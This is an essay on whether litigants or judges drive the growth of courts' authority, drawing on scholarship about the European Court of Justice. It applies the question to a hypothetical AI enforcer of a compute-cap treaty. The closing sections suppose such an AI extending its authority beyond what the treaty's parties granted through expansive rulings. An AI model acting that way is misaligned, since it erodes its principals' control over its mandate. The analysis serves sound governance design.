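# Do Litigants or Judges Drive the Growth of an Enforcer's Authority? The Evidence, and What It Implies for AI Enforcers

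## How an enforcer's authority can grow through interpretation

States, companies and individuals who make an agreement often appoint an outside body, such as a court, arbitration panel or treaty agency, to interpret and apply it. Some of these bodies end up with more authority than the parties gave them. The best-known case is the European Court of Justice, which interprets the law of what is now the European Union, and which social scientists have studied more than any other court except the Supreme Court of the United States. The six states that signed the Treaty of Rome in 1957 included no clause that made European law superior to national law or allowed private persons to rely on the treaty in national courts. The court established both principles in its rulings, with the help of national judges. Stone Sweet (2010), in *The European Court of Justice and the judicialization of EU governance*,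 says that the court in effect "rewrote the Treaty".

Scholars disagree about why an enforcer's authority grows through interpretation. Some attribute it to the parties, who keep bringing disputes that the text does not settle, and others to the judges, who may want power, influence or particular results. The disagreement matters for proposed international agreements about AI because they will also need an interpreter, which could be an AI system.

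### Why somebody has to fill the gaps

An agreement is incomplete when it does not settle what the parties must do in every situation that can arise under it. Practically all agreements are incomplete. Drafters cannot foresee everything, and sometimes they can agree only by leaving a contested point vague. They can shrink the gaps by writing more detailed law, but Stone Sweet notes that the detail has a drawback. *Nature or Nurture?* (Alter and Helfer, 2010) compares the European court with a South American court built on the same design. It adds that governments know all this, and that it is a key reason why they appoint adjudicators. Gap-filling, or deciding a question that the agreed text leaves open, is therefore an ordinary part of an adjudicator's job.

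An invented treaty shows how a gap appears. Two states, Arden and Belmont, agree that neither will carry out a "training run" of more than 10^25 operations, and they appoint an enforcer to apply the rule. In a training run, a developer uses data to adjust an AI model's parameters, which are the numbers inside it. The operations are the arithmetic steps this takes. The cap is typical of actual proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, lists eight proposals, four of which set a strict limit on training, between 10^24 and 10^27 operations. The lowest limit is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). For comparison, DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025, was trained with 3 × 10^24 operations.

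A laboratory in Belmont now trains a model in three runs of 0.9 × 10^25 operations each, a week apart, saving the parameters after each run and loading them for the next. No single run exceeded the cap, but training the finished model used 2.7 times the permitted amount. Arden complains. Belmont replies that the treaty caps runs, not models, and that laboratories stop and restart jobs all the time. Arden answers that the cap is meaningless if a laboratory can avoid it by pausing. Both readings fit the treaty's words. The enforcer cannot avoid favoring one of them, because if it dismisses the complaint as unanswerable, Belmont can go on splitting its runs just as if its reading had been accepted.

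A longer definition would help with this dispute but create others. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book on the danger of superintelligent AI, defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters. Its listed examples include "large-scale" searches over training settings, so somebody has to decide how large a search must be to count. The draft also expressly lets the head of its proposed agency change the computation thresholds at once where inaction would pose a security risk, though the change lapses after thirty days unless the agency's executive council approves it. The parties can see that power in the text when they sign, but the authority that grows out of rulings on words like "run" is harder to foresee.

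### Two accounts of the growth

On the *demand account*, an adjudicator's authority grows because parties bring cases that nobody can decide without filling gaps in the rules. Stone Sweet (1999), in *Judicialization and the Construction of Governance*, gives the fullest theory of this kind. He argues that any agreement between two parties creates a "massive functional demand" for somebody to interpret it, since circumstances change and each side comes to read the same rule in its own favour. When the two cannot settle a dispute themselves, they hand it to a third party, a process he calls triadic dispute resolution. In the example, Arden complains because it fears Belmont's model, Belmont defends itself, and the enforcer answers the question before it. That answer fixes the meaning of "training run" for both states, whether or not the enforcer wanted to do so. Laboratories plan around the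 answer, somebody raises a case it does not clearly cover, and new disputes follow. The account requires no assumptions about what adjudicators privately want, and it can explain why authority keeps growing under judges with very different outlooks.

On the *ambition account*, authority grows because adjudicators seek power, reputation or particular policy outcomes. Alter and Helfer, who dispute this view, report that most scholars of international courts hold some version of it, assuming that judges are "hardwired" to increase their power and that only a lack of opportunity or the fear of punishment holds them back. A good argument for the account is that a question the text leaves open has more than one defensible answer, so the arrival of a dispute cannot by itself explain why the adjudicator picked the answer that enlarged its own role. The enforcer could have told Arden that three jobs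 are three runs and that Arden should negotiate a new clause if it dislikes the result. If the enforcer repeatedly chooses the reading that leaves it with more to supervise, its own preferences are the obvious explanation. Those preferences need not be selfish, since a judge may sincerely want an integrated market, or safer AI, and find that a stronger court is the way to get it.

The two accounts are hard to tell apart because every ruling that extends authority needs both a case and a decision. Courts normally cannot start cases themselves, as Stone Sweet points out. They depend on people who spend money and effort on litigation, and a case gives no guidance for later disputes until a judge resolves it and explains why. Supporters of either account can therefore cite any landmark ruling as evidence.

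Counting cases does not show whether litigants or the enforcer drive the growth. An ambitious enforcer that often sides with complainants will attract more of them, so the number of disputes rises partly because of its ambition. Litigants may also bring only the disputes that invite a broad answer, which will make even a passive enforcer look bold.

An adjudicator also has a *role interest*, a concern that parties obey its rulings and keep using it. It needs both to function, so this interest is different from personal gain. Stone Sweet's own version of the demand account includes such an interest. Suppose the enforcer counts Belmont's three jobs as one run because it expects Arden to leave the treaty otherwise. It is not obvious whether that is ambition or a response to demand. A study that could separate the two would have to hold one factor constant, for instance by putting similar disputes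 before different adjudicators, or the same disputes before an adjudicator with nothing to gain.

### Three measures of authority

"Authority" can mean several things, and some of the disagreement comes from treating them as one. *Caseload* is the number of disputes that come in. The *body of rulings* is the share of the law that consists of past decisions. *Reach* is how far rulings bind the parties beyond what the text says. Stone Sweet's three conditions for the growth of judicial power roughly match these measures: a supply of cases, reasoned decisions, and acceptance by those whom the law governs. Acceptance is a useful check on reach, because a sweeping ruling binds nobody if Arden and Belmont both ignore it.

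An enforcer's caseload can rise without its interpretations adding anything to the rules. Suppose Arden files forty complaints in a year, each alleging that a laboratory in Belmont ran a single job of more than 10^25 operations. For each complaint, the enforcer adds up the operations in the computing logs and announces whether the job exceeded that number. This keeps the enforcer busy, but the treaty still contains the whole rule.

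The enforcer might face a few disputes about detail, such as whether operations count if a hardware failure wiped out their results, or how a laboratory should convert operations carried out in different number formats. Each time, it gives a long, reasoned answer that either follows what the negotiators evidently meant or leaves the states free. After ten years, a lawyer in Belmont has to consult many decisions as well as the treaty, though those decisions demand nothing that the states had not agreed to. The caseload may even have fallen, because people have less reason to sue over a settled question. Alter and Helfer describe courts that interpret busily but stay within their mandate as active without being activist.

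An enforcer's authority can grow sharply from one complaint and one decision. In its first and only case, the enforcer could hold that the cap covers all the computation that ever went into a model, and add that every laboratory must notify it before resuming training from saved parameters. Both states would then be bound by stricter rules than the ones they signed.

Alter and Helfer call rulings of this last kind *expansionist lawmaking*. In these rulings, the court identifies obligations or constraints that narrow states' discretion and that neither appear in the treaty text nor have support in the drafters' intentions. The duty to notify clearly qualifies. The cumulative reading of the cap is harder to classify because the answer depends on what the drafters intended. The enforcer has filled a gap if they meant to limit what goes into a model and forgot about splitting, but the same ruling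 is expansionist if they discussed a cumulative cap and rejected it. Drafters do not always agree on what they intended or leave a record of it.

Under Alter and Helfer's definition, a court can also expand the law, reducing a government's discretion, without ruling against that government. In *Costa v. Enel* (1964), the European court declared that European law prevails over national law, then found that the Italian law in dispute did not conflict with European law. A government can also lose a case without the law expanding. If Belmont carries out one uninterrupted run of twice the permitted size and the enforcer condemns it, Belmont has lost, but the treaty covers no more than it did before.

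### Who can bring a case, and who can undo a ruling

Four features of an adjudicator's legal setting affect how much room it has. The first is whether it has *compulsory jurisdiction*, which lets one party start a case without the other's consent. If both had to consent, Belmont would have good reason to refuse, since it is content with its three runs, and the question would stay open. Alter and Helfer cite the legal scholars Eric Posner and John Yoo, who argue that adjudicators who depend on consent will try to keep their rulings acceptable to governments. If Posner and Yoo are right, compulsory jurisdiction both brings in more cases and frees the adjudicator to decide them as it likes, so it favours growth whether litigants or judges drive it.

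Before deciding a case, a national court can ask a regional court to interpret the shared law. This request, called a *preliminary reference*, allows people who are not parties to the treaty to prompt an interpretation of it. Suppose that Belmont's licensing office stops a company from starting its third job, and the company sues in a Belmont court. The judge asks the enforcer what "training run" means and applies the answer to the company. Neither government asked for the interpretation, and Belmont might have preferred that nobody ask. But the answer takes effect through a judgment of Belmont's own court, which a government cannot disregard as easily as a decision from abroad.

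*Precedent* is the practice of deciding like cases alike, so that the reasons for one ruling serve as a rule for later ones. Stone Sweet observes that an adjudicator makes two rules at once when it explains a ruling, a particular one about past conduct and a general one for future conduct. In this case, the particular rule is that Belmont broke the cap, and the general rule is that jobs that continue from the same saved parameters count as a single run. Arden won the case, but the general rule applies to Arden's laboratories as well. It also constrains the enforcer, at least somewhat, when a similar dispute arises with the roles reversed.

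Finally, the parties may be able to *override* a ruling by changing the rule on which it rests. This is much easier in some systems than in others. Under parliamentary sovereignty, a simple majority can reverse a court's reading of a statute. A change to the European treaties requires every member state to agree, which Stone Sweet considers one of the reasons the court's constitutional rulings survived. Likewise, if changing the treaty between Arden and Belmont takes both signatures, Arden can preserve a ruling it likes by refusing to sign. Alter and Helfer describe overrides as rare, but they mention the Barber Protocol, which many regard as the member states' attempt to curb the effects of a European ruling on pensions.

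Stone Sweet combines features like these into a "zone of discretion", which is the powers a court has received or built up, minus the means others have to constrain or reverse it. He adds that the size of this zone is not enough to predict what judges will do inside it. A wide zone is compatible with both accounts, so we cannot tell from the treaty's design alone which is right.

### What changes if the enforcer is an AI system

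An *AI enforcer* is an AI system that the parties to an agreement authorise to interpret it and apply it to them. Like a court, it would stand between the two sides. A state would deploy the agents proposed in *Treaty-Following AI*, by contrast, for its own purposes, and they would interpret a treaty only to keep their own conduct within it. Replacing judges with software would not remove the gaps in an agreement, so an AI enforcer would still have to decide whether Belmont's laboratory carried out one run or three. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that AI agents carrying out tasks for a user will also have to interpret and use discretion, because instructions are inevitably incomplete and grants of authority ambiguous.

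Suppose this system has no career to advance, no taste for power and no preferred outcome in AI policy. Whether developers could build such a system, and prove that they had, is a separate problem. If authority grows through the enforcer's ambition, this system's authority will not grow that way, whatever its other faults. But if authority grows through demand for rulings, the system's authority will still grow, because Arden and Belmont will keep bringing it questions that the treaty does not answer, and its answers will accumulate into law.

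Judges' ambition and litigants' demand may well both expand the authority of human courts. For an AI enforcer, the main question is whether ambition is necessary. Alter and Helfer conclude that power-seeking may be necessary for expansionist lawmaking but is not sufficient. If it is necessary, an enforcer without ambition could decide thousands of complaints without extending its authority beyond what the parties gave it. If a steady supply of open questions is enough, its authority would grow anyway. Testing the system's motives before appointing it would guard against ambition but not against growth driven by demand. To limit that growth, Arden and Belmont would have to rely on the treaty's terms, especially those on who may file a complaint and whether one state alone can block an override.

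## Stone Sweet's theory: authority built from a flow of disputes

The claim that a steady supply of open questions can build an enforcer's authority rests largely on a model that the political scientist Alec Stone Sweet published in 1999. He wanted to explain how people who start with only a bargain can end up living under an elaborate system of government. The model starts with two parties who have made promises to each other, a third person they can take their disputes to, and their community's rules, customs and shared expectations. Stone Sweet leaves out coercion to see how far authority can grow without it.

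### The four steps

The model is a cycle that begins with rules, because two people cannot make a bargain without some. They need at least a common language and a norm of reciprocity, meaning that people keep promises and return favours. Such rules also prevent many disputes, since each side knows the consequences of breaking its word. When a dispute does arise, the parties can often settle it themselves by citing a rule that predates it and was not made to favour either of them.

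Other disputes are harder to settle. The parties may disagree about what the words mean, one may gain less from the deal than it used to, or one may see an advantage in cheating. The second step is to hand the dispute to an outsider. In Stone Sweet's account, each party compares this with its alternatives, which are to walk away from the deal or to force its own terms on the other side. The outsider may rule against it, but parties who expect to deal with each other for years can expect to win some disputes and lose others, while both keep the benefits of the relationship. Arden can accept losing an argument over how to count wasted operations if the treaty still restrains Belmont.

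At the third step the adjudicator faces a problem. The parties came to her because they thought she was neutral, but each wants her to rule against the other, and whoever loses has a reason to doubt her neutrality. Stone Sweet's *Arbitration and Judicialization* (2011) calls this the "2-against-1 problem". The adjudicator can respond by justifying her decision with rules that the parties already accept. She can also estimate in advance what each will tolerate.

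The diagram is a line whose two ends are the outcomes the two parties most want. From each end, a range extends inward to the worst outcome the adjudicator thinks that party would still obey. She can choose any outcome where the two ranges overlap without provoking either side to defy her. Suppose the enforcer in the invented treaty has to decide how long a laboratory must wait before further training of a saved model counts as a new run. Belmont wants one day and Arden wants a year. The enforcer believes that Belmont would obey a ruling of up to 120 days and that Arden would accept 60 days or more. The enforcer can therefore choose any figure from 60 to 120 days, and 90 gives each side part of what it asked for.

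If Belmont would accept no more than 40 days, no outcome is acceptable to both states, and the enforcer has what Stone Sweet calls a hard case. It can try to talk the two states into moving closer together. If that fails and it decides anyway, it needs reasons good enough to persuade a reluctant loser to comply.

The treaty contains no 90-day rule. The enforcer added one only because it wanted both states to obey, but an onlooker could easily mistake that for ambition.

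The fourth step is giving reasons. A mediator can leave a settlement unexplained because the parties have agreed to it, but the closer a third party comes to imposing a decision, the more she has to justify it by rules. Her reasons guide later cases, but they also show that nobody could have known exactly what the rule was when the dispute began, so the loser can complain that she made it up afterwards. In Stone Sweet's account, she answers by presenting the new rule as a by-product of thinking the case through. She also follows precedent, which amounts to admitting that she makes rules while accepting a limit on how she makes them. He adds that people naturally reason by analogy, so a body of rules tends to expand once anybody starts reasoning from it.

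The parties then resume dealing with each other, keeping in mind how the adjudicator would probably rule. An effective adjudicator makes deals safer, so people make more deals, and more kinds of deals. More deals bring more disputes, and the rulings on those disputes make the rules more detailed. A community could instead ask a legislature for new rules, which Stone Sweet thinks is more efficient because an adjudicator can make rules only one case at a time. But someone then has to interpret the legislation, and if that person has compulsory jurisdiction, she ends up helping to make the law.

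He attaches two conditions to the circle. The people making deals must believe that they are better off with the adjudicator than without her, and she must understand that her decisions carry some weight as precedents. If both hold, he expects third-party rulings to "inexorably" become a powerful cause of political change. Neither condition requires her to want power, since the second concerns only what she understands.

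"Inexorably" is stronger than the rest of the article supports. Anyone in the model can stop the circle. The parties can end their bargain rather than hand over a dispute, the adjudicator can rule capriciously and give no reasons, and a loser can refuse to comply. Stone Sweet himself says that the theory explains such change but does not make it certain. He does insist that people who bring cases cannot control the law that comes out of them. They sue to win a dispute, and they can only partly foresee the rules that accumulate as a result.

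### Simmel and Shapiro on the third party

The idea that a third person changes the relationship between two others comes from the early twentieth-century German sociologist Georg Simmel. *The Sociology of Georg Simmel* distinguishes the mediator, who leaves the final decision to the parties, from the arbitrator, to whom they surrender it. Simmel thought that choosing an arbitrator takes more trust than any other way of getting a decision, because both sides have to believe beforehand that the arbitrator is impartial. In a state court, only the plaintiff needs this trust, because the defendant has to appear whether or not he trusts the judge.

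Stone Sweet makes a similar distinction between consensual and compulsory dispute resolution. In the consensual form, both disputants agree to submit their quarrel to a third party, and her authority comes from that agreement. People who ignore her rulings lose their reputation, others stop dealing with them, and at worst they are banished. In the compulsory form, explicit rules require the adjudicator to consider a complaint, require the parties to obey the decision, and provide for enforcement if someone disobeys.

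Communities have a reason to move from consent to compulsion when migration or the division of labour turns neighbours into strangers, and the old customs can no longer support the amount of business people want to do. They do not always manage it, because people may fail to cooperate in setting up the new rules even though everybody would gain from them.

In *Courts* (1981), the American political scientist Martin Shapiro explains how the loss of consent affects the adjudicator. He starts from the same triad and treats it as common sense that two people who cannot settle a quarrel will turn to a third. If they chose both that person and the norm she applies, the loser has little to complain about. Courts replace the chosen norm with law and the chosen person with an office-holder, so the loser sees a judge he did not choose apply a law he may never have accepted and side with his opponent.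 Shapiro interprets much of what courts do, such as looking for compromises, as an effort to stop the loser from concluding that he faced two against one. Judges also enforce the laws of the regime that appointed them, which no court can fully reconcile with being impartial between two parties.

Stone Sweet took up this problem and asked what law results when judges cope with it. His third party is Simmel's arbitrator, who serves the group by keeping it from splitting. Simmel also described a less benign figure, the *tertius gaudens* or "third who enjoys", who uses other people's quarrels for his own ends. Simmel's best example is the bishop of Rome in the early church. Bishops in conflict over doctrine sought his help, and on principle he sided with whoever petitioned him. Other bishops then had to petition him too, to avoid setting him against them from the start, and in time he gained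 the standing of a decisive tribunal.

Simmel tells this story in a few sentences as an illustration, so it is weak historical evidence. The possibility it describes is still awkward for the demand account. The disputes were real, the disputants brought them voluntarily, and authority followed from the flow of petitions. A count of those petitions would have shown the pattern that Stone Sweet's model predicts. Yet in Simmel's story the petitions came because of a policy of partiality, which is nearly the opposite of what keeps cases coming in the model.

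### Where disputes do not build authority

Stone Sweet concedes in a footnote that his "perpetual motion machine" has not run in most polities, past or present. Sometimes it never starts because the parties prefer the conflict. His examples are the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War, and Irish nationalists and Ulster Unionists, who partly defined themselves by opposing each other. In other disputes, one side can gain only what the other loses, or neither will move from its original position, so a third party has no scope to resolve the dispute.

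Close communities are a more instructive exception. Stone Sweet cites Robert Ellickson's 1991 study of ranchers in Shasta County, California, who took no interest in the law on fences and stray cattle and settled disputes as good neighbours, directly or through quiet mediation. He also cites Jane Collier's 1973 study of the Maya of Zinacantan in Mexico, who preferred their own methods of settlement to the Mexican courts except in dealings with outsiders. Third parties were common in both places, but people did not use them to change the norms or expect the norms to change, so the settlements only restated what everybody knew. When a rancher from Texas moved to Shasta County and openly disregarded local custom, people went to court.

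These communities show that a flow of disputes adds nothing to the rules if everybody agrees on what the rules are. The model depends on demand for interpretation, which arises among people who have no shared custom or whose custom no longer covers their dealings. Arden and Belmont would have plenty of this demand, because their laboratories keep finding new ways to train models.

Parties may also stop bringing cases. Under GATT, the postwar trade agreement, states filed 53 complaints up to 1959 and only seven in the 1960s, before they returned to litigation. The European court also had a limited role under the European Coal and Steel Community, an earlier organisation of the same six states. Alter, in research that Stone Sweet reviews, found that in the 1950s and 1960s the court did little more than check, in conventional ways, whether the community's executive had acted lawfully. She argues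 that this was because governments, firms and unions did not seriously pursue an integrated market in coal and steel.

If Alter is right, the same court expanded the law in one field but not in another because people wanted different things from it. That is good evidence for the demand account, though the two treaties also differed in other ways. Stone Sweet also points to scholars who argue that the court's decisions of the 1950s laid the groundwork for its later constitutional rulings, which would make the contrast between the two fields less sharp.

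In the 1999 article, Stone Sweet expected litigation in the World Trade Organization, GATT's successor, to rise steadily and a powerful supranational authority to emerge there. That forecast has turned out badly. In December 2019 the organisation's Appellate Body lost the ability to hear appeals, because the United States had blocked new appointments until too few members remained. The United States complained, among other things, that the body treated its own past reports as precedent. Other states still wanted a working appeal court. The circle broke because one powerful party no longer thought itself better off with the adjudicator, and the appointment rules let that party act alone.

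The model's conditions are consistent with this, as they are with almost any failure. Whenever an adjudicator's authority stalls, a defender of the theory can reply that the parties must have stopped seeing a benefit in her. To test the theory properly, a researcher would have to measure how much the parties value the adjudicator before finding out whether her authority grew.

### Cross-border trade and litigation in Europe

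Stone Sweet developed the theory without reference to the European Union and then looked for a legal system to test it on. Europe suited him because its legal system was new, had a clear starting date and had left records his team could count. *European Integration and the Legal System* (Stone Sweet, 2005) summarises the results. Trade between member states corresponds to the theory's bargain between two people, and the European court, together with the national courts that refer questions to it, corresponds to the third party.

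Suppose a national regulation keeps an importer's goods out of a country. The importer sues in that country's courts, the judge asks the European court what the treaty requires, and the answer removes the regulation. Other firms see that the market is open and start exporting, and some run into further regulations and sue in turn. Stone Sweet expected this cycle only once national judges had accepted that private persons could rely on European law and that European law prevailed over national law. The free-trade rules also had to be in force, and the main ones were from 1970.

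His team's data, which cover 1959 to 1998, indicate that trade was the main influence on how much people litigated European law in national courts, and that litigation in turn increased trade. Two economists, Pitarkis and Tridimas, later used more sophisticated statistics and also found that the legal system affected trade.

Over time, however, trade had less influence on litigation and European legislation had more. Each new directive gave people new rights to claim, and some of the claimants had nothing to do with trade. Campaigners for women's rights, for example, used European law to challenge national rules. This fits the part of the model in which rules lead to further disputes. It also means that the court was partly creating the demand it responded to, because disputes increasingly arose from European law itself, including legislation that the court's rulings had pressed governments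 to adopt.

### What the adjudicator has to want

The statistics describe what litigants did but do not explain why the court ruled as it did, and Stone Sweet's theory explains little of this either. He gives the adjudicator one "fundamental interest", which is to resolve disputes while keeping the process legitimate in the eyes of those who use it. In his conclusion he speaks more bluntly of her interest in "her own survival", without saying whether he means her job, her reputation or the institution. An interest in the institution's survival would be the role interest described earlier, while an interest in keeping her job would be closer to personal gain. He also admits that he has "no theory of judicial rule-making", meaning how an adjudicator interprets rules and makes new ones, although he thinks his remarks on legitimacy imply the core of one.

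The circle may not need this interest at every step. In the model, the interest leads the adjudicator to explain her decisions, follow precedent and stay within what the parties will tolerate. A duty or a habit could lead her to do the first two just as well. Investment arbitration comes close to testing this. Foreign investors bring claims against states at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes, part of the World Bank group. Each tribunal there forms for a single dispute, so it has no institutional future to protect. According to Stone Sweet, tribunals must give reasons but need not follow earlier awards.

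The tribunals built up a body of precedent anyway. In 2005, the tribunal in *AES v. Argentina* wrote that it was free to adopt an earlier tribunal's solution if it agreed. Two years later, the tribunal in *Saipem v. Bangladesh* held that it had a "duty" to adopt solutions established in a series of consistent cases, unless it had compelling grounds not to. Lawyers on both sides now argue from past awards, and tribunals cite those awards to support their own.

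The test is imperfect because individual arbitrators may hope for further appointments, and Stone Sweet himself thinks they use precedent to make their own lawmaking look legitimate. Still, the arbitrators produced a growing body of rulings without a permanent court that stood to gain from it. Some of those rulings conflicted. Five tribunals considered Argentina's defence that the measures it took in its economic crisis of 2000–02 were "necessary" under its investment treaty with the United States. They gave reasons and consulted precedent but did not settle the question, as two accepted the defence and three rejected it.

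To stay within what the parties will tolerate, however, the adjudicator must care how they react, or at least act as if she did. If she explains every decision and follows every precedent but is indifferent to whether anybody obeys, she will sooner or later issue a ruling that one side will not accept. If her jurisdiction depends on consent, that side will not come back. If it is compulsory and backed by sanctions, she can go on for longer, until the parties find a way to abolish her office or deprive it of resources. One function of the role interest in the model is therefore to stop the adjudicator from deciding in ways that would end the supply of cases. Without it, a human or machine adjudicator might build up a large body of rulings while losing the parties' cooperation.

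The role interest also does not determine which way the law will develop. Stone Sweet says an adjudicator may rule conservatively, giving each side a partial victory under rules that hardly anyone questions, or progressively, naming a clear winner and revising or creating a rule. Either kind of ruling can keep the circle going and add to the body of rulings. But reach grows mainly through progressive rulings, and nothing in the four steps predicts which kind an adjudicator will choose.

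When he applied the theory to Europe, Stone Sweet filled this gap by assuming that the Commission (the union's executive) and the court "primarily work to extend the scope of supranational governance" over markets. The ambition account attributes the same kind of policy goal to judges. The best-developed version of the demand account therefore relies on a premise from the ambition account to explain why the court's authority expanded. His figures on trade and litigation cannot show whether the premise is necessary, because he assumes the court had this aim throughout and never compares it with a court that lacked it.

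## Theories that credit judges' own aims

Stone Sweet assumed that the European court wanted to extend supranational governance, but he left open why its judges would want that. Theories that credit judges' own aims differ on the motive. A judge might want more power for her court, or particular policies, or she might care mostly about her reputation, her free time and her next job. She might also believe in a legal project such as European integration. Scholars often treat these aims as one, although each leads to different predictions.

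### Four things a judge might want

According to Alter and Helfer, two works in particular present European judges as seeking power for their institutions. In one of them, from 1991, the legal scholar Joseph Weiler argued that national courts went along with the European court's claims partly because they gained from doing so. A judge in a low-ranking court could send a question to the European court and use the answer to set aside an act of her own parliament, a power that only the highest court had previously held in Italy. Weiler also credited the quality of the legal arguments and the example of courts in other countries, and he admitted that any explanation was speculative.

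In *Europe Before the Court* (1993), Burley (who later published as Anne-Marie Slaughter) and Mattli drew on neofunctionalism, the leading theory of regional integration in the 1960s. Alter (2009) describes it as an account in which integration succeeds by appealing to individuals' self-interest. On this view, judges gain influence from a growing body of European law, lawyers gain business, and the apparent neutrality of law keeps politicians from interfering.

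If judges want power, we would expect a court to claim authority even when the claim doesn't affect who wins. The European court did this in *Costa v. Enel*, where it declared European law supreme and then let the Italian law stand. We would also expect lower courts to refer questions more eagerly than high courts, since they have more to gain, and Weiler reported that they did. Only interviews and private papers could show whether national judges thought in these terms.

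Other scholars think judges mainly want *policy outcomes*. The best-known theory of this kind is the attitudinal model, which the political scientists Jeffrey Segal and Harold Spaeth developed for the US Supreme Court. In the model, each justice considers the facts of a case and votes for the result that fits her political views. Justices can do this because they serve for life and no higher court can reverse them. The model predicts that votes will split along ideological lines, and that new appointments will change the results even if the law and the supply of cases stay the same. It also predicts that judges will sometimes give authority away. A judge who dislikes environmental regulation will deny her court the power to enforce it, whereas a judge who wanted power for its own sake would not.

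Richard Posner, an American appeals judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, proposed more ordinary motives. He argued in 1993 that judges maximise the same things as everybody else, including reputation, leisure and career. He later developed the idea with two co-authors. *Moneyball for Judges*, the New Republic's review of their work, lists such motives as satisfaction in doing the job well, the prospect of promotion, good relations with colleagues, income and leisure. Judges also dislike having a higher court reverse them.

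These motives help explain why the Supreme Court is sometimes unanimous and sometimes divided. In *The Behavior of Federal Judges*, Epstein, Landes and Posner (2013) point out that more than 30 per cent of its decisions are unanimous, which is hard to explain if justices simply vote their politics, and that more than 60 per cent have dissents, which is hard to explain if the law dictates the answer. They argue that earlier studies went wrong by ignoring the burdens of voting. Writing a dissent takes time and may annoy colleagues, so a justice who disagrees only mildly may go along with the majority.

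This theory predicts that dissents become rarer as the workload grows, and that judges who hope for promotion behave differently from those who don't. It does not clearly predict that authority will grow. A judge who values free time has no reason to want a larger caseload. She may prefer a narrow ruling because it is quick to write, or a broad one because it will settle many similar disputes at once.

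The remaining aim is *belief in a legal project*. Alter studied lawyers, scholars and officials who promoted European law as a cause, and she contrasts their commitment with the self-interest described in neofunctionalist theory. A judge who believes in the project will make sacrifices for it that other judges would not. Even if she favours free markets, her commitment to integration will lead her to uphold a European labour rule that she would have voted against as a politician. She will also give work to another European institution if that strengthens the project as a whole, even though her own court loses by it. Her commitment should be visible in what she did before her appointment, when she had no judicial power to protect.

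Suppose Belmont asks the enforcer to let national inspectors, who are strict and well staffed, check data centres for forbidden training runs. An enforcer that wanted power would refuse and claim the inspections for itself. One that wanted tight limits on AI would agree because the national inspectors are stricter, and a lazy one would agree to save work. An enforcer committed to the treaty as a shared system might insist on joint inspections, even if they were less strict at first.

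Real disputes seldom separate the motives this well. The European court's rulings of the 1960s strengthened the court, opened markets, built judges' reputations and advanced integration, all at once. They are therefore poor evidence for any one of these four aims, even if they strongly suggest that the judges had some aim of their own.

### How far a judge can go

Governments can frustrate any of these aims by overriding a ruling, refusing to comply with it, or declining to reappoint the judge. In the strategic version of the ambition account, a judge pursues her aims only as far as she expects governments to allow. Many scholars who take this view borrow from principal-agent theory, which studies how someone who delegates a task can keep control of whoever carries it out. As Alter and Helfer summarise it, these scholars predict that international courts will expand the law less where states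 can easily revise the rules, where judges serve short or renewable terms, and where states can punish judges for decisions they dislike.

The threats affect different motives. An override undoes a policy the judge wanted but does not affect her salary. Non-compliance damages the court's standing. Refusing to reappoint a judge hurts her career, but governments can target the right judges only if they know how each one voted. The European court makes that difficult by issuing a single judgment without published dissents. Keohane, Moravcsik and Slaughter (2000), in *Legalized Dispute Resolution*, add that judges from some countries may face retaliation when they return home after their term. They also count money and staff as conditions of independence, because a court without them cannot handle many cases or establish the facts for itself.

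In a hypothetical dispute with made-up numbers, the possible rulings lie on a scale of reach from 0 to 10. The treaty's text supports a ruling of 3, and the judge would prefer 8. The governments would prefer 4, but changing the treaty is troublesome, so they would tolerate any ruling up to 6 and override anything higher.

A judge who prefers 8 but cares about survival, her own in office or her court's, rules 6, the closest she can get to 8 without provoking an override. A judge who prefers 8 and doesn't care about survival rules 8, and the governments then amend the treaty, which moves the law to 4. A judge with no view of her own rules 3, or wherever the better argument leads. She rules 5 if one side convinces her that the treaty's purpose requires it. She would rule 7 if the better argument led there, and the governments would override her too.

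So self-interest can restrain a judge as well as push her to expand her court's power. If the first judge wanted 8 because it would make her court more powerful, the same wish for power made her settle for 6. The law also ended up with more reach under her than under the second, bolder judge. Removing self-interest from an enforcer could therefore move its rulings in either direction, depending on whether it still has a policy view.

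A judge can show restraint without being concerned about survival. One who cared only about policy and thought ahead would also rule 6, because 6 is closer to what she wants than the 4 she would get after an override. She needs only an aim that an override would set back and enough foresight to anticipate the override.

The table shows how each judge would rule if the governments' limit changed but the text and the judges' own views stayed the same.

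| Judge | Limit of 2 | Limit of 4 | Limit of 6 | Limit of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers 8, cares about survival | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Prefers 8, no concern for survival | 8, then override | 8, then override | 8, then override | 8 |
| No view, follows the text | 3, then override | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With a limit of 9, the first two judges rule alike, and nobody could tell from their decisions which was watching the governments. With a limit of 2, the judge who cares about survival enforces less than the treaty requires. A state that relied on the treaty would have good reason to worry about this, though critics of ambitious courts seldom do.

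### Does independence make tribunals go too far?

Governments could also try to keep rulings within their limits by controlling who judges. Posner and Yoo (2005), in *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals*, argue that this works better than giving judges independence. They call a tribunal dependent if the disputing states appoint its members just for that dispute. In an independent tribunal, judges have fixed terms and protected salaries, and jurisdiction is compulsory. Many tribunals fall between the two.

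In their theory, states use tribunals because they need neutral information. Their example is the Chamizal Tract, on the Rio Grande. The United States and Mexico had agreed that their border would follow the river if it shifted gradually through erosion but stay where it was if the river suddenly changed course. In 1864 the river flooded and changed course. Nobody had good records of where it had run just before the flood, and each country claimed the whole tract. If each side's experts supported their own government, a third party who heard them all could produce a more credible account of what had happened.

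There is no world government to enforce that third party's decision. Posner and Yoo think the loser would comply anyway for fear that the other state would retaliate, which is also why it had respected the border before the dispute. This only works if both states trust the tribunal. Members of a dependent tribunal know that dissatisfied states will not use them again, so anyone who hopes for more appointments has to avoid looking like either side's ally. Posner and Yoo worry that independent judges, who lack this incentive, will follow moral ideals or favour groups and states that are not parties to the dispute.

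Posner and Yoo compared the performance of six international tribunals and concluded that greater independence did not improve it and might have harmed it. The European Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights were the obvious counterexamples because both were fairly independent and successful. Posner and Yoo attributed the Court of Justice's success to unusually strong political and economic unity among European states.

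The Chamizal case itself fits their theory poorly. In 1911 an arbitral commission gave the United States the part of the tract that erosion had produced and Mexico the part that the flood had affected. The United States rejected the award. The commission had to settle only one dispute between two states, and it still misjudged what one of them would accept.

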